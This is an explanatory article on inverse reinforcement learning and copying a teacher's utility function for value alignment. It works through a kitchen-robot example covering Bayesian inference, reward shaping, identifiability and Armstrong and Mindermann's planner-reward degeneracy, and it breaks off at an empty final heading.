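# Copying a teacher's utility function as a route to value alignment

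## What it means to copy a utility function

Copying a teacher's utility function is a proposed way of giving an artificial agent its goals. The agent, called the student, watches a teacher act, works out what the teacher is trying to achieve, and then pursues the same thing itself, so an engineer doesn't have to write the goals down. The teacher may be a person or another machine. The proposal is part of value alignment, the study of how to make machines act on goals that people would endorse. Its appeal is the idea that a student that values exactly what the teacher values should act for the teacher's good.

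Writing goals by hand is harder than it looks. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its example. A driver constantly balances keeping a safe distance, staying away from the kerb, holding a reasonable speed and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed he could state how much weight each consideration should get in "driving well". In an essay for Edge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions. A machine that is very good at maximising the wrong function still makes bad decisions, and Russell complained that AI research had left the choice of function to others.

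### Utility, reward and policy

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent picks the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A *policy* specifies the agent's action in every situation, or a probability for each possible action.

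Most tasks take many steps, and for those researchers build utility up from *rewards*, one number per step. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. The value of a policy π is then the expected sum

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

where R is the reward function, s₀, s₁ and so on are the states that the agent passes through when it follows π, and γ is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many papers slide between "reward" and "utility", mostly without harm. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) keep the two apart and note that a reward function may be the sparser of them: a game can pay one point at the very end, while a player has preferences about every position on the way.

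### The copying rule

Write u_T for the teacher's true utility, û_T for the student's estimate of it, and u_S for the utility on which the student acts. The copying rule is

u_S ← û_T

and the whole procedure has four steps: observe, infer, adopt, optimise.

Suppose a household robot watches its owner, Ines, make breakfast for a month. She grinds coffee beans, heats water in a kettle on the gas stove, and drinks the coffee hot. When a cup goes cold during a phone call, she pours it away and makes another. Making coffee takes twelve minutes, and she goes without it when she is late. She shuts the kitchen door before grinding the beans only if the baby is asleep next door.

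The robot infers weights from these observations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hot cup for Ines adds 10 points, each minute she waits subtracts half a point, and waking the baby subtracts 20. The robot adopts those weights as its own utility function. It then optimises by searching everything it could do for the policy with the highest score. Ines's own routine scores 10 − 6 = 4. She has forgotten about an electric kettle at the back of a cupboard. With that kettle and the door shut, coffee takes four minutes and the score is 10 − 2 = 8, so the robot uses the electric kettle.

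Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. Inferring a utility function doesn't commit anyone to adopting it. Adoption, represented by the arrow in the copying rule, is a separate decision that needs its own justification. For example, a lecture from McGill University (2024) lists modelling adversaries among the uses of IRL, and a player who works out an opponent's goal does not usually adopt it.

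### Imitation, copying and service

Three designs can look alike to someone watching the robot in the kitchen. In the first, imitation, the student copies the teacher's policy, π_S ← π̂_T, without inferring its purpose. Abbeel and Ng programmed about the simplest possible imitator as a comparison for their own method. It repeats the expert's action in any state where it has seen the expert, and acts at random everywhere else. In Ines's kitchen, such a robot would heat water on the stove every day and score 4, but on the morning when the gas is off, it would have no demonstration to repeat and would act at random.

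A robot that has copied Ines's utility function does better in both respects. It finds the electric kettle, which no demonstration contained, and can still rank the remaining options when the gas fails. It can also have a different body. A one-armed robot can't hold the grinder the way Ines does, but it can look for its own way to make a hot cup. The Brown University slides give using the same reward on different hardware as a purpose of IRL. Abbeel and Ng observed that the entire field of reinforcement learning presupposes the reward function to be "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a car that blindly retraced an expert's path on a highway would crash because the traffic is different every time.

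The drawback is that a student that looks for better means will also consider options the teacher had ruled out without saying so. Suppose the baby was asleep on every morning the robot observed, so the robot always saw the door shut and took it for a habit. Its estimate then leaves out the baby. Leaving the door open saves a minute, which raises the estimated score to 8.5 but lowers the true score to −11.5. The imitator, which shuts the door simply because Ines does, still scores 4.

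Serving the teacher's utility is a different design. In Russell's essay, a domestic robot watches its owner make coffee, but he insisted that the robot "is not learning to desire coffee or tea". It learns to play its part in a decision problem with several agents so that human values are maximised. A serving robot maximises the expected value of u_T, whatever u_T may turn out to be, and uses the estimate û_T only as its current evidence, whereas a copying robot maximises û_T itself. As long as the estimate is right, the two may behave identically. But suppose Ines starts locking the electric kettle away. The serving robot treats this as evidence about the utility it is trying to maximise, whereas a copying robot that has already adopted its estimate treats the lock as a fact about the house, like a jammed drawer. The best-known version of the serving design is the assistance game, in which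 both human and robot aim to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is.

### From Russell's question to the teacher-student formalism

The McGill University lecture starts its timeline in 1964 with Rudolf Kalman's work on inverse optimal control, which seeks the objective for which a given controller is optimal. Russell posed the problem under its present name, inverse reinforcement learning, in 1998. The task is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given records of what it does in varied circumstances and what it senses, and a physical model of its surroundings and body. The observer does not have to adopt that reward function. One early motive was to explain the behaviour of foraging bees and singing birds.

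Two years later, Ng and Russell worked out the mathematics for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, a difficulty they called degeneracy. They gave two algorithms for the case where the observer knows the complete policy and a third for the more realistic case where the observer has only a limited batch of trajectories. To choose among the candidate reward functions, they proposed a heuristic that favours the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse policies.

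Abbeel and Ng then turned IRL into a method for learning a task, though the method copies less than its name suggests. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a state, R(s) = w · φ(s), with the weights w unknown. If μ(π) is the list of discounted totals of each feature that a policy π collects over time, the value of the policy is w · μ(π). Their algorithm starts from a random policy. It finds weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection, and repeats until the margin is smaller than a chosen ε.

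At that point a mixture of the collected policies has nearly the same feature totals as the expert, so its value is within ε of the expert's for *every* weight vector of bounded size, including the true one. The student does not need to learn which vector is true, and Abbeel and Ng said that their algorithm may not recover it. The number of demonstrations that suffices grows roughly as k log k for k features and does not depend on the number of states, which is an advantage over memorising what the expert did in each state. Still, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post that compares this method with a scheme for mimicking a human, reasonably treats the intermediate "reward function" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the student's attempts so far.

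In Ines's kitchen, a robot that matches her totals of hot cups, minutes waited and babies woken will do as well as she does however those totals are weighted, but it will also wait twelve minutes. The theorem guarantees roughly 4 points. It does not guarantee the better result possible with the electric kettle, because the student has to know the real weights to improve on the teacher. The guarantee also applies to the environment of the demonstrations and does not by itself extend to a new kitchen. The best-known early guarantee in this literature therefore covers the part of utility copying that is closest to imitation.

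Later work changed the inference method more than the aim. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time. It models a teacher who takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one.

Yuan and Zhu (2023), in *Communicative Learning*, include the copying step in an explicit theory of teachers and students. Each agent has a mind that contains a description of the current situation, a model of how the world works, beliefs about both, a policy, a utility function that assigns a number to each state of the world, and mental dynamics, which are the rules by which the mind changes as messages arrive. The utility covers what the agent cares about, the loss from mistakes and the cost of actions. The theory has six minds: the teacher's,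 the student's, each one's picture of the other's, a common mind for what both know that they share, and "God's mind", which is the world as it really is.

This modelling helps because a student who knows that the teacher is trying to help can learn faster. In Yuan and Zhu's toy example, a teacher must indicate one of four sets, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {4, 5} or {1, 2, 4, 6}, by naming numbers that belong to it. If the target is {4, 5} and the examples are random, the student can only gradually come to suspect that 6 is not in the set, as it keeps failing to appear. A helpful teacher would use 3 to indicate {1, 2, 3}, since no other set contains it. That leaves 1 and 2 to indicate {1, 2, 4, 6}, which in turn leaves 6 to indicate {4, 5, 6}. A single 5 therefore identifies {4, 5}. This reasoning fails if the teacher is careless or has other aims, but the formalism excludes those cases by assuming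 that the agents are cooperative and not deceptive.

The article discusses copying the teacher's utility only briefly. In utility learning, the student watches the teacher's choices and infers her utility, assuming, as economists do, that rational agents act to maximise it. For example, a robot watches a person fold T-shirts and learns which states of the shirt she values. The student then "may choose to adopt a similar utility function". The formula for this step is easiest to read in Yuan's (2022) dissertation, *Communicative Learning*, which shares the article's title and much of its text. It is the copying rule in different letters: u_B ← u_AinB, where A is the teacher, B is the student, and u_AinB is the student's estimate of A's utility.

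The wording is permissive ("may choose", "similar"), and the passage doesn't specify when adopting the estimate would be wise or good for the teacher. Yuan and Zhu's next sentence is firmer, stating that in communicative learning the agents will update and align to a common utility. Elsewhere they explicitly assumed that learning brings the utility functions into line. The formalism therefore describes what copying is and provides a way to make it fast, but it can't be evidence that copying works out well for the teacher, because it assumes that the two utilities will agree.

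Their one worked case of value alignment is a game in which a human commander directs three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. Only the commander knows how much weight the team should put on saving time, inspecting suspicious devices, exploring tiles and collecting resources. The scouts propose moves, the commander accepts or rejects them, and the scouts revise their estimate of her weights as they go. Standard IRL instead learns from recorded demonstrations. Yuan and Zhu stated the goal as u_A = u_B, with a second equation requiring that the commander also be right about the scouts' utility. The game is an easy test of the copying rule because the scouts have no values of their own to overwrite, and the team has a single score, so the question of who benefits doesn't arise.

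### What counts as success

There are several ways to score how well a student has copied its teacher's utility function. Yuan and Zhu used a loss that measures the gap between the teacher's and the student's performance at a task. For the scout game, Yuan tracked the rank correlation between the scouts' estimated weights and the commander's true ones. That shows whether the scouts have the goals in the right order of importance, but two sets of weights can agree on the order and still favour different paths. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) counted surprises, meaning tasks in which an agent acting for a human does worse than she would have done. Their agent tries to minimise that number over a series of tasks, but a plain count gives a minor failure the same weight as a serious one.

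*Regret* avoids these troubles. It is the teacher's true utility under the best possible policy minus the teacher's true utility under the student's policy:

Regret = max over π of V_T(π) − V_T(π_S)

Here V_T is a policy's value under the teacher's true utility function, and π_S is the policy the student chose. In the kitchen the best policy is worth 8. The robot with the correct copy has a regret of 0, the imitator has a regret of 4, and the robot that left out the baby has a regret of 8 − (−11.5) = 19.5. Regret also ignores differences between utility functions that don't affect behaviour. If the robot doubled every weight, its utility function would look quite different from Ines's, but it would behave the same way. It is more worrying that a strong optimiser can turn a small error in the weights into a large loss. In the Edge essay, Russell wrote that the field did not yet understand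 how far better decision-making raises the risk from small errors in value alignment.

Low regret requires three things. First, the inference must be correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave two reasons why this is difficult: several reward functions typically fit the same policy, and the student needs a model of how the teacher's preferences produce her behaviour, which in humans is a very complicated relationship. Second, the copied utility must keep the right beneficiary, since a robot that copies a taste for coffee could end up making coffee for itself. Third, the copied utility must include everything that matters, as the example of the baby showed.

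The teacher's utility function has to be worth copying, and regret doesn't measure whether it is, because it takes her utility as the standard. Humans, in Russell's words, are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed". If Ines wants a sixth coffee of the day that is bad for her, a robot with zero regret will pour it. Several students also need to coordinate. Two robots with perfect copies of her utility function can each correctly decide, given what each knows, to make a pot of coffee now, and so make two pots.

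## Inferring the teacher's utility from behaviour

A student must estimate the teacher's utility function before it can adopt it. This is easiest when the student already knows how the teacher turns preferences into actions, including how often she makes mistakes. A student that is wrong about this can become confident in a false estimate. Even a student that knows all this can't determine the whole utility function from behaviour. How much that matters depends mostly on whether the student will act in the same environment in which it observed her.

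### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian IRL treats the teacher's reward function as an unknown and spreads probability over the candidates. The student starts with a *prior* p(R), which is how probable it considers each candidate R before watching. It also has a *likelihood* p(D | R), the probability that a teacher with reward R would produce the demonstrations D. Bayes' theorem, in the form that *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, turns the two into a *posterior*:

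p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D)

Here p(D), the total probability of the demonstrations over all candidates, makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

The likelihood often comes from the *noisily rational model*, in which the teacher picks better actions more often without always picking the best:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her in state s. Q(s, a) is the discounted reward she can expect if she takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards, so filling a kettle can have a high Q even if it brings no reward itself. β measures her reliability. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best action. To get the probability of a demonstration with many steps, *Showing versus Doing* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions. This suits a teacher who is just doing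 the task, but one who demonstrates to inform a learner may choose differently.

Suppose the robot in Ines's kitchen considers two candidates. Either she prefers coffee, with utility 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, or she prefers tea, with the utilities reversed. The robot gives each candidate a prior of 0.5 and knows that β = 2. One morning Ines makes coffee. The probability of that choice is e²/(e² + 1) = 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 if she prefers coffee and 1/8.39 = 0.12 if she prefers tea. With equal priors, the posterior probability that she prefers coffee is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. If she makes coffee again the next day, the likelihoods become 0.88² = 0.776 and 0.12² = 0.014, and the posterior rises to 0.98.

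Each coffee multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, and each tea divides them by the same number, so a tea on the third morning would take the robot back to 0.88. If Ines were less reliable (β = 0.5), the first coffee would have raised the posterior only to 0.62. If she were perfectly reliable, one coffee would raise it to 1, but a coffee followed by a tea would be impossible under both candidates, leaving the posterior undefined. The noisy model allows for slips, which is a good practical reason to use it.

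The copying rule needs one utility function, but the robot has two candidates, each with a probability. It can adopt the more likely candidate or the probability-weighted average, in which coffee is worth 0.88 and tea 0.12 after the first morning. These options can lead to different actions. Suppose the robot could also bring a tray with both drinks, worth 0.9 to Ines whichever she prefers. A robot that adopted the more likely candidate would bring coffee (1 against 0.9), while one that adopted the average would bring the tray (0.9 against 0.88). After the second coffee, both would bring coffee.

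### What no amount of watching settles

The figure of 0.98 compares only the two candidates on the robot's list, and other reward functions may fit just as well. If Ines gets the same reward whatever happens, such as zero, every action is optimal, including whatever she did. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that more data can't help here, since a person with no preferences may happen to behave exactly like a person who has some. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would have to misjudge somebody who wasn't indifferent. They therefore let the algorithm output anything when the person is indifferent and required it to identify every other reward function.

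The noisily rational model avoids the problem because an indifferent Ines would choose coffee only half the time. Ten coffees in ten mornings are about 290 times more probable if she has the preference for coffee described above than if she is indifferent.

Behaviour also doesn't determine the scale or zero point of the teacher's reward. Amin and Singh proved that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states represent the same preferences. This result applies to tasks that never end. If the teacher can finish early, an extra point per step is an incentive to take longer.

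If the teacher is noisily rational, the scale of her utilities does affect her behaviour, and a student that knows β can infer it. With utilities of 2 and 0, Ines would choose coffee on 98% of mornings rather than 88%. But a utility gap of 2 with β = 1 predicts the same choices as a gap of 1 with β = 2, so the student can't recover the scale without knowing β.

*Potential shaping* is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, with 0 for states that end the task, and change the reward to

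R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state to which the action leads and γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this transformation in 1999, and it never changes which policies are optimal. Along any path the added terms cancel, because the γΦ(s′) from one step offsets the −Φ(s′) from the next once discounting has shrunk it. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the teacher can't change the state in which she starts.

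Suppose finished coffee earns Ines 10 points, making it takes two steps (heat the water, then brew), and γ = 0.9. The potential is 5 for having hot water and 0 for every other state. The shaped reward gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for heating the water and 10 − 5 = 5 for brewing. The discounted total from the start is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, the same as the original 0.9 × 10 = 9. The copied reward makes it look as if Ines enjoys hot water for its own sake. But a robot using it gains nothing by repeatedly heating water and pouring it away, because pouring it away loses 5 points and the round trip nets 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

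We cannot tell from any record of the teacher's choices which version of her utility function is true. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, a noisy policy of this kind depends only on the differences between the values of actions in the same state, and shaping shifts all of those values by the same amount.

A formula in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes plain how much freedom remains. It applies to a teacher who fits the maximum causal entropy model and takes every action with some positive probability. Choose any numbers ν(s) for the value of being in each state. Exactly one reward function then reproduces both those values and her policy π. Leaving out the time index, it is

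r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)]

With ν set to zero everywhere, the reward is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that Ines takes action a in state s. So the theory that she values only keeping to her own habits fits her behaviour perfectly. A student that adopted this reward would in effect be an imitator. The paper, which lets rewards vary over time, narrows the set of possible rewards with assumptions, for example that the reward rarely changes. The designer has to provide these assumptions because they aren't contained in the demonstrations.

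*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) confirms that if a reward depends on state and action, the student can recover it only up to shaping, however rich the data. If the reward depends on the state alone, the student can recover it up to an added constant, but only if the environment's transition probabilities meet a further condition. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the analysis from finite sets of states and actions to far more general spaces, where the student still cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping.

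### Which ambiguities are harmless

A student doesn't need the teacher's exact utility function if every remaining candidate would lead it to the same acts. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test. Ambiguity in a data source is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions the data can't distinguish produce the same result in that use. The paper also identifies what ambiguity remains for several data sources even with unlimited data.

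A perfectly optimal teacher's policy determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions best in every state. For example, if Ines always makes coffee, her behaviour doesn't show whether tea is a close second or disgusts her. If she is noisily rational, how often she slips and makes tea shows how much less she likes it. Her policy then determines the reward up to potential shaping and what Skalse and colleagues called *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same. Suppose Ines buys a mixed bag of coffee beans that turns out to be dark half the time and light half the time. If dark beans are worth 2 to her and light beans 0, the bag is worth 1 on average. If those values are swapped, the bag is still worth 1, and she buys it just as often.

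Scaling, shaping and redistribution don't change which actions are best, so they don't matter for a robot that stays in the same environment and computes an optimal policy there. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the sources they examined are good enough for that purpose. One exception is error-free ranking of pairs of trajectories, which gives the order of two outcomes but not the size of the gap between them. The robot needs that size to weigh risky options.

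### What changes in a new environment

The original and shaped rewards both fitted every demonstration, but they can lead to different behaviour when the kitchen changes. The robot might store the shaped reward as a table with one number for each combination of state and action. In the kitchen where it watched Ines, turning the stove knob always produced hot water, so the table gives 4.5 points for turning the knob. If the gas is off one morning, the knob does nothing. A robot with the original reward, which gives 10 points for finished coffee and nothing for anything else, looks for another way to heat water. A robot with the shaped table can stand at the stove and collect 4.5 points at every turn of the knob, for a discounted total of 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45, which is five times what the coffee was worth at the start.

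The problem arises when points are given for the action of turning the knob. The shaping formula gives them for getting hot water, so turning a knob that produces none earns nothing. Shaping in that form is harmless in every environment. But demonstrations in a kitchen with a working stove can't show the robot whether the points are for turning the knob or for getting hot water.

Rewards that depend on outcomes are vulnerable to redistribution instead. If the shop starts selling bags that always contain dark beans, a robot that has inferred that Ines likes dark beans values the bag at 2, while one that has inferred that she likes light beans values it at 0. Skalse and colleagues proved this more generally. For any actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, and any choice of expected rewards for those actions, some reward function fits all the data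 from the old environment and yields exactly those expected rewards in the new one. The proof requires rewards that depend on the resulting state. If rewards depend only on state and action, there is nothing to redistribute, though the problem with the robot at the stove remains.

Amin and Singh gave a less contrived example, a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. Its routes fit two explanations. Either only x is rewarding, or square y is rewarding too, though less so, and the agent passes through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that y does attract it. In another maze the agent goes to y instead of x, which shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

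### Watching the teacher in several environments

Amin and Singh asked how much a student could learn if it could put the teacher in any environment it liked. Their procedure first offers the teacher choices between pairs of states until it has found the best and the worst. For every other state, it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the teacher is close to indifferent. If Ines is indifferent between getting tea for certain and a 30% chance of coffee (with nothing otherwise), tea is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for coffee. The procedure recovers everything about the teacher's utility function except its units. One environment can contain many such choices at once, so the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and a precision of ε.

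Amin and Singh considered such control unrealistic and also tested a student that could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 each, and the rest nothing. Even the best of their many estimates from a single maze had an average error of more than 5 points on its worst square.

A student may not need to identify the teacher's reward fully. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward transfers even without full identification if the environments' tables of transition probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that no table is a weighted sum of the others. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) start from earlier findings that two sufficiently different environments can be enough, and ask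 which environments the teacher should demonstrate in. Their student first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate, then requests each demonstration in the environment expected to give the most new information about the reward. The upper bound on its loss in the worst available environment then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments are available.

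Tests of the method used small random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Each student learned from 100 demonstrations and then faced 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst-case loss, which is closely related to regret, multiplied by 100. The first column is for training environments that differed from one another to a similar degree, and the second is for those that differed unevenly.

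| How the student learned | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, chosen environments, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, chosen environments after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Imitation, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the last two rows, a reward inferred from a single environment did worse in new environments than plain imitation. This counts against the usual argument for copying a utility function, which is that a reward transfers better than a policy. The environments were tiny and artificial, so the result may not hold elsewhere, but we would expect it from the example of the robot at the stove. Most of the improvement in the first column came from watching the teacher in more than one environment. Choosing the environments cleverly helped mainly when they differed unevenly.

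In a second test, with 100 mazes to choose from, the student without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as a student that took the mazes in turn did after 100. This student often asked for mazes in which walls blocked every goal. Such mazes are useful because a teacher who wanders evenly around one shows that all the squares within reach are equally good.

More demonstrations don't help the student learn a feature of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. Villin and colleagues' guarantee has a separate term for this, which stays the same however long the student watches. If the baby is always asleep next door at breakfast, the robot won't learn from another year of watching whether Ines shuts the kitchen door because of the baby, but it might learn this from one morning when the baby is at its grandmother's.

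The teacher's environment also includes other people. In a game, each player responds to the others, and *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that a student may be unable to recover a player's exact reward from one fixed pair of policies. The paper instead aims for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one.

### What a value means and how much it weighs

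So far the student has inferred a single reward function. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two parts. The *value grounding* scores each course of action on each named value, such as efficiency or sustainability, and so defines what the value means in that setting. An agent's *value system* is its overall ranking of courses of action, which depends on how much weight the agent gives each value. The paper assumes that everyone in a society shares the same grounding but that people differ in the weights.

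The running example is a driver with two routes. The short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver weights efficiency at 2 and sustainability at 1, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway. The driver therefore takes the motorway, even though efficiency counts double and the city route is quicker. The weights mean little without the grounding, because changing the units of either score would change the result.

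The student learns the grounding and the weights from different data. For the grounding, it receives pairs of trajectories, each pair with a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one trajectory serves the value than the other. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues preferred comparisons to demonstrations because someone who always picks option a over b and c reveals nothing about how b compares with c. Skalse and colleagues' results support this choice, since with unlimited data, noisy comparisons between short fragments of behaviour determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, provided the errors follow the assumed formula. Once the student has the grounding, it infers an agent's weights by IRL, adjusting them until its own policy visits each state and takes each action as often as the agent does.

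One of the two simulated tests involved firefighters who balance professionalism against proximity, defined here as saving as many lives as possible even at high risk. The student recovered each agent's weights to within 0.002. This was easier than inferring weights from real people's behaviour, because the student worked from the agents' exact policies and the agents acted only on the named values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real data about sequential decisions.

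The other test used part of Shanghai's road network, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. The student reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly, but it sometimes got the weights wrong. One simulated driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the student inferred 0.148 for sustainability, 0.405 for comfort and 0.447 for efficiency. On these roads, quick routes also tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry and a driver who also cares about fuel can take the same routes. When the student used its weights to compare random pairs of routes, it still agreed with the driver 95% of the time.

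The error would matter more if the roads changed. Suppose the city opens a tunnel that uses 2 units of fuel and takes 1 unit of time, while the old road uses 1 unit of fuel and takes 1.2 units of time, and both have a discomfort of 1 (the numbers are invented). With the driver's true weights, the weighted total is 1.00 for the tunnel and 1.13 for the old road, where lower is better. With the inferred weights, the totals are 1.15 and 1.09, so the student would choose the slower old road to save fuel, which the driver doesn't care about. The student could have avoided this mistake by watching the same driver in a city where the quick routes burn more fuel.

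## When the student misjudges how the teacher chooses

The robots in the last section knew how Ines chooses and only had to learn what she wants. A real student knows neither, and because Ines's behaviour depends on both, a student that misjudges how she chooses will also misjudge what she wants.

A robot that assumed β = 2 saw Ines make one coffee and raised its probability that she prefers coffee from 0.5 to 0.88. Suppose a second robot has the same prior and sees the same coffee, but assumes that Ines tends to pick the worse option (β = −2). If she prefers coffee, this robot expects her to make it with probability e⁻²/(e⁻² + 1) = 0.12. If she prefers tea, it expects her to make coffee with probability 0.88. After one coffee, it therefore puts the probability that she prefers tea at 0.88, and after two coffees at 0.98. It adopts that utility function and brings her tea every morning. Watching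 her on more mornings won't correct this, because a coffee lover with β = 2 and a tea lover with β = −2 both make coffee 88% of the time.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this result. It models the teacher's way of choosing as a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the student already knows π and the environment perfectly, so the student can predict everything she does and has nothing left to learn by watching her.

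Even so, every reward function is compatible with π, because we can pair any R with the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The table lists this planner and three others, and shows what a student would do if it adopted the reward function paired with each.

| Planner | Reward | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns π | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
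| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | Imitates Ines |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | Anything except what Ines does |
| Flips the sign of the reward, then plans as Ines really does | Her true reward times −1 | Whatever is worst for Ines |

Armstrong and Mindermann called the first three pairs degenerate. In the last row, the two sign changes cancel, so the pair predicts exactly what Ines does. The robot that brings tea has made this mistake.

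Watching the teacher in several environments helps a student that knows how she chooses. It doesn't help here, because the reversed pair makes the same predictions as the true pair in every environment. The possible harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann used a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that for any policy the student follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. The student can't rule out that reward function, because the teacher's behaviour is compatible with all of them.

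When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. No compatible pair can be much simpler than π, because a program that produces the pair can also produce π by applying the planner to the reward. The degenerate pairs consist of π and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The reversed pair is the true pair with two minus signs added, so the two are too close in complexity for a preference for simplicity to separate them.

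It probably also favours the degenerate pairs over the true one, though this is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a planner has to include the size of each bias for people to accept it as a fair description of a human, and that π doesn't contain this information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of what people would pay for chocolate doesn't show how much of the amount is due to the bias and how much to their liking for chocolate.

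The formal results assume a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true pair is a single character and every alternative is enormously long. This assumption is weak for the reversed pair, because any ordinary language can flip a sign with very little code.

### Assumptions and evidence that break the tie

People work out each other's preferences every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share *normative assumptions* that can't be learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational.

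Such assumptions can be modest. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 99% to β = 2 and 1% to β = −2. If Ines keeps making coffee about as often as a coffee lover would, the probability that she prefers coffee climbs towards 0.99, the number the designer put in, and stays there. A kitchen robot doesn't need to be more certain than that, so the reversed reward is not much of a practical threat. Ordinary biases are harder to handle, because a designer can't dismiss them as absurd.

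Ines can also tell the robot what she likes. Formally, speech is a kind of behaviour, and if her planner reversed everything, she would say the opposite of what she means. Her words therefore help only if the robot assumes that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is much easier to accept than a complete list of her biases, and a single sentence from her may settle a question that a year of watching her breakfasts leaves open. Her answers are still imperfect evidence, because people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

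Evidence about the teacher's internal workings could also help. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has gone by the probabilities, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has taken his confidence as a sign of strong cards. In this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If Alice were a program, we could look in her code to see which explanation is right. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below 50%. But this works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no named variables.

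### Why unlimited data does not identify mistakes

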